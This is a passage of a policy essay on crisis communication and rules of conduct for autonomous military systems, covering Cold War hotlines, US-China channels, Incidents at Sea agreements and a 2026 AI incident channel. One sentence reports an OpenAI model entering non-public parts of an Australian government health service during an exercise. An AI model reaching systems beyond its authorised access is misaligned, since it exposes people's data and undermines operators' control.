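Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments try to manage what states do instead of what they possess. For example, A could promise to keep its uncrewed vessels at least a kilometre from B's crewed warships. B's radar would detect a violation within minutes, whether the vessel was autonomous, remotely piloted or broken. In the illustration, p would be close to 1, and A would reveal almost no secrets. Kahl's proposal that the two countries notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms would also be fairly easy to check,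 since large exercises are hard to hide.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the other side can respond only after a violation, when the damage may already be done. B would know that the vessel had come too close but not why. A could also obey the rule for years while preparing to break it on the first day of a war. In cyber operations, the behaviour itself is often hidden. B may not discover a network agent for months, and may be unable to prove who sent it.

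### Treaties without inspectors

Governments sometimes accept limits they cannot fully check. CNAS (2022) points out that states have refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can lead rivals that had relied on informal understandings to sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge. But states can sometimes verify a treaty without inspectors, as with the naval treaties, when spies could count the battleships.

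Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to check because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has never had a standing system of inspections. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

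The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, because admitting the leak would have exposed the violation. American officials suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Moscow denied it until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992.

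The convention still seems to have done some good. The Perry World House collection credits norms against biological weapons with at least slowing the weapons' spread to smaller states and non-state groups. The inequality suggests that even a slight chance of exposure was enough to deter most governments, because biological weapons are hard to control and of doubtful use in battle, which kept G small, though Soviet leaders evidently thought the gain was larger.

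By the same reasoning, an unverified promise to keep computers from launching nuclear weapons would be more likely to hold than an unverified ban on uncrewed vessels that fire autonomously.

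## Direct lines between governments

After A's patrol vessel rams the frigate, B cannot inspect the vessel's software, and an inquiry into its records would take weeks. With a direct line, A can explain within minutes what happened, whether or not B asks first. Rivals have sometimes set up such lines quickly, because neither government has to give up a weapon or open a base to inspectors, but they have found it harder to get the other side to answer.

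### From the missile crisis to a working link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow communicated largely through letters that officials had to encode, send and translate. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter outlining a settlement. The Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode it, and a tougher letter arrived before Kennedy had answered. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his urgent cables through Western Union, a commercial telegraph company whose messenger collected them by bicycle. To save time, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his final acceptance on 28 October.

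Schelling and others had suggested a direct line before the Cuban missile crisis, but the United States and the Soviet Union pursued the idea seriously only afterwards. The United States proposed a link at the Geneva disarmament conference in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The memorandum of understanding they signed on 20 June took effect at once, and the link began operating on 30 August, ten months after the crisis. Only two governments had to agree, the US Senate did not have to vote, and neither side had to give up any military capability.

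### How the link worked

The link carried only text, although films usually show a red telephone. Each end had teleprinters, which typed out incoming messages. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Written messages spared leaders the errors of hurried interpreting and left both sides with the same record. They also gave leaders time to read and consult before replying. Freeman and McFarland (2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*) think a text line could still offer that advantage.

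The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco served as a backup in case an accident cut the cable. A Finnish farmer reportedly cut it once with a plough.

The cable crossed four other countries, so the two sides encrypted their messages with tapes of random digits. A teleprinter represents each character as five binary digits. If a letter is 10010 and the next five digits on the tape are 01110, the machine sends 11100, with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. The receiver repeats the operation with a copy of the tape and gets 10010 back. An eavesdropper without the tape cannot work out the letter, provided nobody uses the same stretch of tape twice. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. The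 method was publicly known, so neither had to show its rival the secret cipher machines it used elsewhere.

Operators tested the link every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, usually by sending literary passages or other harmless text. They would therefore find a fault before anyone needed the link.

Upgrading the link took longer than creating it. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which entered service only in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and photographs. *Call Me Maybe*, a report for the philanthropic group Founders Pledge, warns that existing hotlines combine Cold War systems with newer technology and might fail in a nuclear war, a cyberattack or a solar flare.

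### The wars of 1967 and 1973

Moscow first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the day Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked whether the United States would help stop the fighting. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the message reached him first because the teleprinters were in the Pentagon, and that he had to have the circuit extended to the White House. The Americans asked the Moscow operators how to address Kosygin and began their reply "Comrade Kosygin". Soviet officials wondered whether President Johnson was mocking them.

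The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages during the war. The most relevant here concerned an accident on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for the United States entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and that they would only investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

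Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took effect the same day, so neither government had to act.

In October 1973, during another war between Israel and its neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the link to complain that Israel was violating a ceasefire. But his most dangerous message, a warning on 24 October that the Soviet Union might intervene alone, went through Dobrynin, who read it to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger over the telephone. The United States put its forces on a higher alert worldwide and sent its answer through the Soviet embassy. The fast link was available, but American officials wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert.

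Historians generally regard 1967 as the better case for the link, because the link let both leaders show quickly that they did not want to join the war. Its own effect is hard to measure, since diplomats were also talking at the United Nations and through embassies. Freeman and McFarland call such channels critical to preventing escalation in the Cold War and quote Caspar Weinberger, a later defence secretary, who found the link "invaluable in major crises". *Call Me Maybe* is more cautious. It calls the effectiveness of hotlines highly uncertain and their most important use, limiting or ending a nuclear war, untested. The *Liberty* message is good evidence for a narrower benefit, which is that a government can explain a military movement before its rival has to interpret it.

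### Washington's calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. American officials proposed a line between the defence ministries in the early 2000s, and China agreed in February 2008. The two countries added video in 2015 and a line for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland, who trace this history, found that Beijing rarely uses the lines when a crisis breaks out, though their cases include calls and messages outside the formal hotlines.

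| Year | Event | American attempt to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft mistakenly bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US intelligence aircraft collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
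| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cannot reach their counterparts |
| February 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses Austin's call |

These cases show that the lines are unreliable, but none of the crises led to war, so they do not show how much harm a failure to communicate would do in a worse one. The 2016 incident comes closest to a dispute over an autonomous system, because the seized craft had no crew and nobody's life depended on a quick answer. Neither side appears to have used the defence line.

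Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for Beijing's behaviour. Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that would encourage the United States to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Refusing a call can serve both purposes by punishing the United States for the incident and leaving it unsure what China will do next.

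### When silence pays

Suppose B calls and A considers not answering. If B gives ground because it cannot tell what A intends, A gains 1. If B assumes the worst and escalates, A loses 4. Let q be the probability that B gives ground, and let answering leave A where it was. Silence pays if

q − 4(1 − q) > 0

which means q must be above 0.8. If escalation could cost A 99 instead of 4, q would have to be above 0.99. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government will answer when it fears the next step more than it values the advantage of silence.

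Events in 2020 and 2023 fit this reasoning. In 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be imminent, so it had a strong reason to listen. In 2023 the United States had already shot down the balloon, and refusing Austin's call carried little obvious risk.

Autonomous systems could make it more dangerous for a government to stay silent in a crisis, without that government realising it. If government A stays silent while government B's commanders rely on software that marks A's other vessels as hostile, those commanders may act sooner than A expects. A would have less reason to stay silent if it knew how quickly B's forces might respond, but B has military reasons to keep that secret.

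According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officials do not want to talk to Washington until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. Lower-level officials could also face accusations of foreign influence if they spoke to Americans. An American caller cannot tell whether an unanswered call is a deliberate tactic or means that officials are waiting for instructions.

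Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues for learning from the Cold War hotline. Freeman and McFarland also cite Ruhl's case for a text line that confirms receipt without requiring a formal reply. A junior Chinese officer could then acknowledge a warning without committing the government to anything. This would help when the government is slow to decide, but a leadership that wanted to frighten Washington could forbid even the acknowledgement.

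Unofficial contacts can help too. In 2020, retired officers and scholars had told the Pentagon about Beijing's fears, so Milley knew what to say. Some Chinese experts also want more official contact. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, said that better crisis communication would reduce risks for both countries, and pointed to growing concern about a military incident in the South China Sea.

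### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan set up a hotline in 1971 between their directors-general of military operations, the senior officers who oversee those operations day to day. The two armies also use it for routine business along their disputed frontier.

On 7 May 2025, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in response to an attack by gunmen that killed 26 people. India's director-general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and warned of a severe response. Over the next three days, both countries used missiles and large numbers of drones.

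On 10 May the Pakistani director-general called Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop. President Trump credited US mediation for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly.

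The hotline failed on 7 May and worked on 10 May with the same equipment. By then Pakistan had retaliated and could accept a ceasefire without appearing to have backed down. The hotline let two officers with authority over their forces agree when the ceasefire would start. A government that feels it must retaliate may treat an early call as a demand to surrender, even if the caller is sincere.

An early call can help more after an accident. If A tells B within minutes that A has lost control of its own vessel, B's leaders can hold back without accepting that A had a right to ram the frigate. The call has to reach them before they promise their public a response.

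### The agreements of September 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began to plan a line specifically for AI. Their presidents put talks on AI on the agenda at a summit in Beijing in May, and on 23 July a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, met China's executive vice foreign minister (Robson, Stars and Stripes, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming talks as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side.

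Security experts from both countries published proposals that month. As Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other was attacking. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI among the proposals, along with human control over major cyberattacks.

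The Chinese and US teams held their first exchange on AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those talks, the US team proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council did so on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, and both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The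 White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing expected it in November.

The word "superintelligence" would matter if an official used it to decide what to report. It usually means AI far more capable than people, which would exclude a patrol vessel's navigation software. The White House seems to use the term for AI in general, but neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notifications the governments would send each other.

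Washington also set a limit when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A line for reporting accidents fits within that limit more easily than a treaty, because each government keeps its own rules and decides what to tell the other.

The two countries also agreed that their armed forces would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement ran to one page and gave few details. Neither article says whether the memorandum would cover autonomous systems.

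### October to early December

US and Chinese military officials held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the two sides. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relied on the Pentagon's account. In a statement published by Global Times (2026), China's defence ministry spoke of carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentions a signed agreement.

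On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile summarised a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements within the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum. If the report is right, China's reluctance to answer calls was not the only obstacle.

Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the United States and China planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), Al-Sayed wrote on 18 November that the presidents "may discuss" setting up the channel, with the US and Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 as a possible model.

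Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the next day and agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But by 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue, a working incident channel or a signed military memorandum. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

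By then, 71 days had passed since the White House announcement. In 1963, Washington and Moscow also took 71 days to get a link working after signing their memorandum. That memorandum specified the circuits, the equipment and the delivery of the code tapes, whereas Washington and Beijing published no such details when they announced their channel in September 2026.

### What an AI incident channel must specify

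Five questions matter most for a channel that officers could use during a crisis. Public statements partly answer two of them.

| Question | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which events trigger a message? | Serious incidents involving either country's advanced models, with no threshold |
| Who answers? | Nothing about staffing |
| How fast must they respond? | Warnings should be swift, but there is no deadline for a reply |
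| How can they prove a message is genuine? | Nothing |
| What may they disclose about a malfunction? | Nothing |

As a trigger for warnings, the word "serious" leaves officials too much to decide. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The article also describes an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to send a warning. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, but Beijing would have had to rely on an American company for that finding.

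A rule that covers only incidents "caused by AI" would also fail when speed matters most, because A's engineers may need days to find out whether software, jamming or a solar storm sent the vessel off course. A better trigger would be the vessel's failure to obey commands near a foreign warship, which A's operators would know about much sooner and could report before anyone knew the cause.

The person who answers a direct line needs enough authority to acknowledge a message and quick access to someone who can stop the system. Bessent's Treasury led the talks for the United States but does not command ships. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier mismatch at the two governments' 2024 AI talks in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

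Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with subgroups for technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives. They would adapt existing military lines for incidents involving AI in the physical world. This makes sense for an incident involving a patrol vessel, but an AI agent that strays into a missile-warning system could concern intelligence agencies, military commanders and an AI company at once. Unless there is a rule for passing messages between the coordinating group and the military lines, each office may assume that the other has handled the warning.

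The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" if they lack agencies able to set thresholds and follow through. Even a line that worked perfectly would not help a duty officer who had to wait for five departments to agree on a reply.

A single response deadline cannot cover every kind of reply. The receiving terminal could confirm delivery automatically within seconds. A duty officer could confirm within five minutes that a person had read the message, and say within thirty minutes whether the government was holding its forces back. A technical explanation might take weeks. These figures are illustrative, but separate deadlines would let a slow bureaucracy meet the early ones. Even the fastest reply could not help a crew with fifty seconds to shoot down a missile, but it could still influence the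 decision whether to fire back.

**Proof that a message is genuine.** A text line removes the danger of a cloned voice, but an intruder could still send or alter text. The tapes of 1963 would not have fully prevented this, because someone who intercepted a message and correctly guessed one of its words could have changed the digits to spell another word of the same length without seeing the tape. Modern terminals can attach an authentication code, which is like the hash on a vessel's sealed records but takes a secret key to compute. An intruder without the key could not forge a message or change one unnoticed. Diplomats could deliver the keys by hand, as they did the tapes.

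The code proves that the message came from someone with the key, but the sender could still be lying. The code also doesn't protect against a hostile program that has taken over the terminal. The terminal should therefore be separate from ordinary government networks, and the two sides should have a second way to confirm an unusual message.

A useful first message could be short. Government A could tell government B that it lost control of an unarmed vessel at 2:14 a.m., give the vessel's position and last known course, say that it has ordered its other vessels to move away, and ask B to keep its distance. It could add that the cause is unknown and that the message is not an admission of fault. None of this would reveal how the vessel's software recognises ships or copes with jamming.

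B could also check part of the message against its own radar. The explanation would become more credible if A's other vessels turned away, but B would have good reason to doubt it if they kept closing in.

Later exchanges would involve harder choices. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A might tell B about a navigation fault and say that A had taken every vessel with the same software out of service, without sharing the code. B would then know whether to expect another failure the next night, though it would still have to trust A about how many vessels used that software.

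## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Rivals have also agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. These rules aim to reduce collisions, whereas a call on a direct line can only explain one afterward. The best-known is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It is binding but did not require either navy to give up any weapons. Most proposals for managing autonomous systems in disputed waters start from this agreement.

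### Four years to an agreement

During the 1960s American and Soviet forces shadowed each other at close range. Aircraft flew low over ships, warships deliberately bumped each other, and both sides carried out mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes two of the worst cases. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier during flight operations. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

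The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval delegations then needed only two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs keeping the talks practical and out of politics. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The process took 50 months, including 32 spent waiting for the Soviet Union to agree to talks.

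Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons for the Soviet change of mind. Fear of escalation was probably the most important. A 1970 Soviet naval exercise with more than 200 ships showed how many vessels could be close enough to join a fight that began with one collision. The Soviet Union had also started sending intelligence ships to watch the American coast, where the US Navy could harass them in return. Finally, relations between the two governments were improving.

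A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that another reason the Soviets wanted rules was that their admirals worried some young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to operate near American warships far from home. A navy that doubts its own navigation software has a similar reason to want rules today.

### How the agreement works

Under the conduct rules, ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing vessels or light up those vessels' bridges. Surveillance ships must keep a distance that avoids "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they follow, where "embarrassing" means hampering their movements. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution and may not perform aerobatics overhead.

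None of these rules sets a minimum distance in metres, so a captain has to judge what "well clear" means at a given speed and in given sea conditions. This suited experienced officers, but programmers will need numbers or some other test that a machine can apply.

Under the agreement, ships also use international signals when they manoeuvre within sight of each other. During the first year, the two navies added their own signalling system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. As a rule, each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its embassy in the other's capital. This kept most disputes within naval channels, where an officer could admit a mistake without publicly embarrassing his government.

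Every year delegations from the two navies review the past year's incidents. Vice Admiral John "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his team not to posture or show interest in Soviet secrets. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the Soviet delegation's luggage missed its connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

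The complaints procedure faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. At the next annual review, the Soviet delegation was conciliatory.

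### How much credit it deserves

The number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral cited by Pedrozo. Winkler also describes a substantial drop over the first decade, and in 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement does not account for all of the 60% fall in incidents. Redden and Saunders found that incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before the agreement existed, partly because Washington had expressed its concern. They rose again in 1970 with the large Soviet exercise. The number of incidents evidently depended on politics and on how many ships were at sea, so a comparison that starts from a bad year will overstate the effect of whatever came next. The improving relations that made the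 agreement possible would probably have reduced harassment anyway.

Particular episodes are more informative than the totals. During the Middle East war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The 1983 case is better evidence because behaviour changed shortly after a complaint under the agreement, although the account comes from the American side. But in February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships off Crimea during a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters. The rules seem to have helped two navies that already wanted fewer accidents, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from using a collision to make a legal point.

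The two navies kept meeting after the Cold War. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

### The agreements that followed

Other governments have copied the 1972 agreement, and the two original parties extended it with a second binding agreement, which the American and Soviet military chiefs signed in June 1989. It took effect on 1 January 1990. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, covers four peacetime dangers: straying into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, harmful interference with command networks, and hampering the other side's forces inside a "Special Caution Area" designated by both governments. It lists the radio frequencies on which crews should call each other. If one side reports interference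 and the other finds that it is the cause, the side causing it must stop.

Pacific navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. It sets out safety procedures and standard messages, but it is voluntary. Redden and Saunders pointed out that an earlier version also had no procedure for settling disputes.

A 1998 agreement between the United States and China commits their armed forces to consult regularly on maritime safety. The American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they recalled the Cold War, and the agreement omitted the special signals of the 1972 model. The rules of behaviour come from a 2014 memorandum, with a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes these understandings as ambiguous and voluntary.

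| Agreement | Binding? | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Not covered: aircraft must be "manned" and warships must have a crew |
| US-Soviet Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | Yes | Apparently covered, but only for four kinds of activity |
| US-China consultation agreement, 1998 | Yes, on holding consultations | No detailed rules of conduct |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | No | Uncrewed vessels do not count as warships |
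| US-China rules of behaviour, 2014 and 2015 | No | Uncrewed warships apparently excluded; aircraft rules unclear |

American and Chinese officers last reviewed the 2014 rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) called the exchange "candid, pragmatic and constructive" and reported that the two sides discussed ways to improve safety, but did not mention uncrewed systems. The wider military memorandum that the two governments promised in September is a separate text.

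Analysts have disagreed for years about whether Washington and Beijing need a binding agreement like the one from 1972. Pedrozo argues against one, partly because it would cover only the two armed forces. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. Two of them were civilian cargo ships, which tried to snag its towed cable and then stopped in its path. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have applied to them. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, also found that talks on naval risk had left out coastguards and maritime militias, some of them heavily armed.

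Redden and Saunders thought the existing maritime rules were adequate if China chose to follow them. In their view, Beijing harasses American surveillance ships near its coast because the danger may persuade Washington to stay away. A clearer rule would make violations easier to identify but would not remove the motive for them.

### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) describes how they harassed it for nearly half an hour, flying close and dumping fuel over its wings and sensors. The operators had to crash the drone into the sea after one fighter clipped its propeller, and Moscow later gave the two pilots medals.

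Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, observed in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that these manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. That agreement protects only "manned" military aircraft. The 1989 agreement applies to any military aircraft except spacecraft, with or without a crew. But dumping fuel on a drone and hitting it fall under the four dangers it covers only if they happen inside a designated Special Caution Area.

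Redden and Saunders found no universally agreed, written procedures for encounters between military aircraft in international airspace. Civil aviation rules cover military aircraft that intercept civilian ones, but air forces otherwise rely on a custom of flying with "due regard" for safety.

At sea, the first problem is the definition of a warship. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, in the version published by the U.S. Coast Guard, requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and to be "manned by a crew". According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the American and Chinese rules of 2014 define a military vessel by referring to the later law of the sea convention and the Pacific code, which seems to exclude uncrewed craft.

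Several duties also make little sense without people on board. Under the 2014 rules, commanders should not shine a light at another ship's bridge or a laser at its personnel. The rules do not prohibit the nearest equivalents for a drone, which are blinding its camera and jamming its control link. The collision regulations need new provisions on lights, distress signals and the responsibility of a remote operator.

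Amending the 1972 agreement could be simple in principle, since much of the problem lies in its definitions. In August 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, listed it among the agreements the two countries could refresh, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A new definition probably would not have changed the behavior of pilots who received medals for the collision, but it would have given the United States a specific breach to raise through the attachés and at the next annual review.

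### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave around other countries' forces. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would not have to be binding, but Horowitz and Scharre wanted it in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

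They favoured rules about visible behaviour, which the other side can check. They also hoped for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, a government could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every government did the same, none would have a reason to fire first.

This "shoot-second" posture would be stable only if the machines never misidentified anything as an attack. Otherwise, two vessels could exchange fire while both followed the declared rule. If A's vessel misidentified a signal flare as gunfire and fired in response, B's vessel would correctly identify that as an attack and fire back.

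Kahn took up the idea in 2023, calling it an Autonomous Incidents Agreement and arguing that the technology was mature enough for armed forces to use, but that governments could still shape it because its final military form was uncertain. The idea has attracted some interest in China, where Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the military, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

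Shugart proposed three steps in the 2024 CNAS report. The United States and like-minded Pacific countries would first declare that they will apply the existing rules to their uncrewed craft. Washington would then seek small amendments with Beijing. A fuller agreement could follow, with working radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind their navigation sensors, and a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

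Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This makes the package easier to accept, but a government could drop the rules in a crisis, when they would matter most. After a declared suspension, the other side's captains would at least know to keep further away.

### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested these ideas in 2023 in a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through an imaginary crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran it. The participants included serving and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and specialists from leading AI companies. Founders Pledge, which helped pay for the project, does not mention any Chinese officials in its published account.

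In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines in the area, and war seems close. Schneider divided the participants into groups and told each group that different confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis. Each group then worked out how events might unfold.

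The participants concluded that the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart gave three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its machines to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and frame later negotiations. And even if Chinese drones behaved erratically, American ones would not add to the confusion.

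The exercise suggested, however, that either side might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, because attacking a drone would let it show resolve without killing anyone. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, between a warning and an attack on people. He therefore expects the rules to help mainly in ordinary times, by preventing accidents that could start a crisis.

Both conclusions are plausible, but they come from experts imagining what governments would do. American participants could judge fairly well what the US Navy would give up under the rules, but they were less able to predict whether Beijing would treat a lost drone as a minor escalation or as an attack.

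### A sample set of rules

A short agreement between A and B for peacetime encounters might contain four rules.

1. Every uncrewed craft carries its country's markings and broadcasts its identity and position. An armed surface vessel also shows an agreed light.
2. Its operators answer calls on an agreed frequency. If it loses contact with them for ten seconds, it broadcasts a loss-of-control signal, slows down and turns away from crewed ships.
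3. It stays at least a kilometre from the other side's crewed ships. In return, the other side's crews stay at least 500 metres from it, drop nothing on it, and do not blind its sensors or jam its controls.
4. It fires only after an officer has approved the particular target. If it loses contact, its weapons lock.

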